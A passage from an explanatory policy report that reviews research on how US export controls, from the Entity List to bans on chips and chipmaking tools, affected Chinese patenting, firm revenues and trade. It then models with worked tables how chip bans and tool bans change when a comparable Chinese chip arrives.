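- Availability from other countries was one of the reasons officials considered for dropping a product. Companies in the comparison group may therefore have had an easier time finding foreign supplies, and less reason to innovate.
- China's 2006 technology plan came a year before the rule and may have favoured many of the same products. The researchers found no difference in patenting trends before 2007, but the plan could have taken effect at about the same time as the rule.
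- The records of who supplied whom begin in 2014. A company that invented a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would appear in the data as if it had been their supplier all along, which could exaggerate the effect.
- The rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched companies more closely. The rise in patents was.

Patents are also only a step towards a product. The researchers did not measure whether Chinese suppliers eventually sold goods comparable to the American ones.

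*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found instead that being added to the Entity List reduced companies' patent applications. The paper identified 182 listed companies in a patent database. Their applications fell by 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality, compared with those of companies in the same sector with similar patent histories. The main estimate covers companies listed between 2013 and 2019, so it largely predates the controls on AI chips.

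The whole decline came from companies that had earlier worked with American inventors, which helps explain why the results differ from those for the 2007 rule. That rule took away goods, which a company could try to replace, while a listing also disrupted research partnerships. Cao and colleagues did find a modest rise in patents among Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the listed companies' fields, which agrees with the study of the 2007 rule on suppliers.

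Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that being placed on the Entity List significantly increased patent applications and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Such companies can raise money more easily than most, which may have helped them respond. The World Bank team's finding of a decline is somewhat more convincing because the team adjusted for quality, and a count of applications can rise without any improvement in technology. But several other recent papers also found increases, and the question remains open.

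Even companies that file more patents may be doing badly. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared the accounts of 149 companies on the Entity List with those of similar companies not on it. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% on average, with no significant effect on solvency. The sample is a small part of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list because a company needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, which excluded companies that closed soon afterwards. The averages also hide large differences between companies. For example, SMIC has been on the list since 2020 and had record revenue in 2026.

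### Where the purchases went

Substitution appears in trade data sooner than in patents. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly exports of 32 product categories from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under new US controls on China with other products and destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

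These sales mostly reflect foreign availability that already existed, since ASML and Tokyo Electron were making such machines long before the controls. Chinese factories were also stockpiling because they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions, so part of the increase was probably temporary. Some of the equipment shipped from outside the United States came from American companies. CSIS found that American toolmakers' sales in China rose from 1.6 times the equipment exports recorded from the United States in 2021 to 3.1 times in 2024, as the companies shipped more from places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

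*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined both the American suppliers and the Chinese customers whose relationships were broken by export controls. Chinese companies under controls lost American suppliers but added enough Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies already selling to them gained revenue. The data show the number of supplier relationships, but not the quality of what the new suppliers delivered.

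American suppliers of these Chinese companies lost 8.6% of their revenue and cut employment by 7.1%. Their share prices fell 2.5% relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion. They had not made up for the lost customers within three years. The encryption industry lacked this kind of evidence in the 1990s.

So far, though, there is little sign of the decline in chip research that critics of the controls expected lost sales to cause. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after October 2022. Research spending rose by 68% at the companies that the controls affected and by 27% at the others. The controls are very unlikely to have caused this difference, because they targeted products for AI data centres, and demand for those was booming outside China. The affected companies might have spent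 even more with full access to China.

### Satellites and rare earths

People often cite US controls on commercial satellites as an example of export controls that created competitors. In 1999 Congress moved communications satellites to the munitions list, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. One of them, Chinasat 6B, went into orbit in 2007.

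The company was already a serious competitor in 1999. The control gave it a reason to redesign its product, and American makers lost business, but demand for satellites also slumped in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the control caused. In 2013 it emerged that the redesigned product still contained some controlled American components, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. By then Congress had allowed the President to loosen the control, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, though exports to China remained banned.

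China was the seller in the case of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It cut its export quotas sharply in 2010, when it mined about 97% of the world's supply. Alfaro and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and to more innovation in industries around the world that use the metals. But China still mined about 70% of the world's rare earths in 2024, even though buyers had strong reasons to find alternatives and plenty of money to do so.

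### A substitute that arrives three years early

An export control can speed up a foreign substitute and still deny the buyer a lot of equipment. Suppose a buyer wants 100 machines a year for 15 years, and only an American company makes them. Without a control, a local company develops an equivalent machine by the end of year 10 and then takes half the market. With a control, the local company has its machine by the end of year 7 and supplies all the buyer's machines from then on, so the American company never regains the business.

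| Years | American sales without the control | American sales with the control | Machines denied to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| 8–10 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–15 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,250 | 0 | 700 |

The control denies the buyer seven years of supply. The American company loses 1,250 sales, and 550 of those losses gain the government nothing because the buyer has the local machine by then. People who care mainly about the first seven years will call the control a success, but those who care about the industry in year 15 may not.

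Changing the assumptions can change the verdict even for people who agree about what matters:

- **Leakage.** If stockpiles, smuggling and sellers in third countries provide 60 of the 100 machines a year, the control denies only 280 machines. The American company's loss is the same.
- **A faster substitute.** If the local company needs only two years under the control, the buyer goes without 200 machines.
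- **Growing demand.** If demand grows by 50% a year, the first seven years account for less than 4% of the machines the buyer wants over the 15 years. The control then denies a small share of the total, though those early machines may be the most valuable if an early lead in AI lasts.
- **A market that would have closed anyway.** If the buyer's government would have shut out the American company after year 10 regardless, the loss that brings no denial falls from 550 sales to 300.

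The example also leaves out the value of keeping the buyer dependent. Without the control, the buyer would still have no substitute in year 8 or 9, so the United States could cut off supply in a crisis, an option it loses with the control. But without the control, the buyer would also own 700 American machines by year 8, which a later ban would not take away.

### Why chip controls and tool controls can pull in opposite directions

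A ban on exporting American chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. A ban on exporting chipmaking tools makes it harder for them to serve those customers, so it can delay a Chinese chip comparable to the American ones even as it helps Chinese toolmakers. Suppose a chip ban alone brings the comparable chip forward from year 10 to year 7, a tool ban alone delays it to year 13, and the two effects cancel out when both bans apply.

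| US policy | Comparable Chinese chip arrives | Years the buyer goes without | Years American chipmakers have the market to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and tools | Year 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ban chips only | Year 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ban tools only | Year 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Ban both | Year 10 | 10 | 0 |

ITIF's position is close to the third row, which keeps China buying American chips the longest but denies it nothing in the meantime. McGuire's is close to the fourth, which denies China the most. The second row is the worst for anyone who wants to delay Chinese chips, because it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the machines to supply it. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that American policy has partly ended up in the second row. The ban on EUV machines has kept Huawei's output low, but Chinese chipmakers have continued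 to acquire older immersion machines and use them to make advanced chips.

A chip ban today would probably speed up Chinese chips by less than three years, because their makers already have enough customers. Huawei cannot meet its existing demand, and more orders would not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Higher prices and profits can pay for new factories, but this takes several years and depends on the machines being available. In 2022, by contrast, the main obstacle for Chinese toolmakers was that many factories did not want their products, and the loss of foreign competitors removed that obstacle.

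Tool controls may therefore delay Chinese chips in the short run but become less effective in the long run as domestic tools improve. Controls on the parts inside the tools similarly slow Chinese toolmakers now but give Chinese makers of lenses, lasers and valves a reason to catch up. How long the delay lasts depends on the hardest part to replace, which for advanced lithography is probably the optics or the light source.

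The United States moved towards selling chips to China while restricting chipmaking tools when it approved H200 sales in January 2026 and Congress took up the MATCH Act. But selling chips can reduce the incentive to replace them only if Chinese companies can buy them. While the Chinese government keeps most H200s out, Huawei has a protected market whatever the United States allows, and American policy can slow Chinese chipmaking mainly by restricting the supply of tools, parts and memory.
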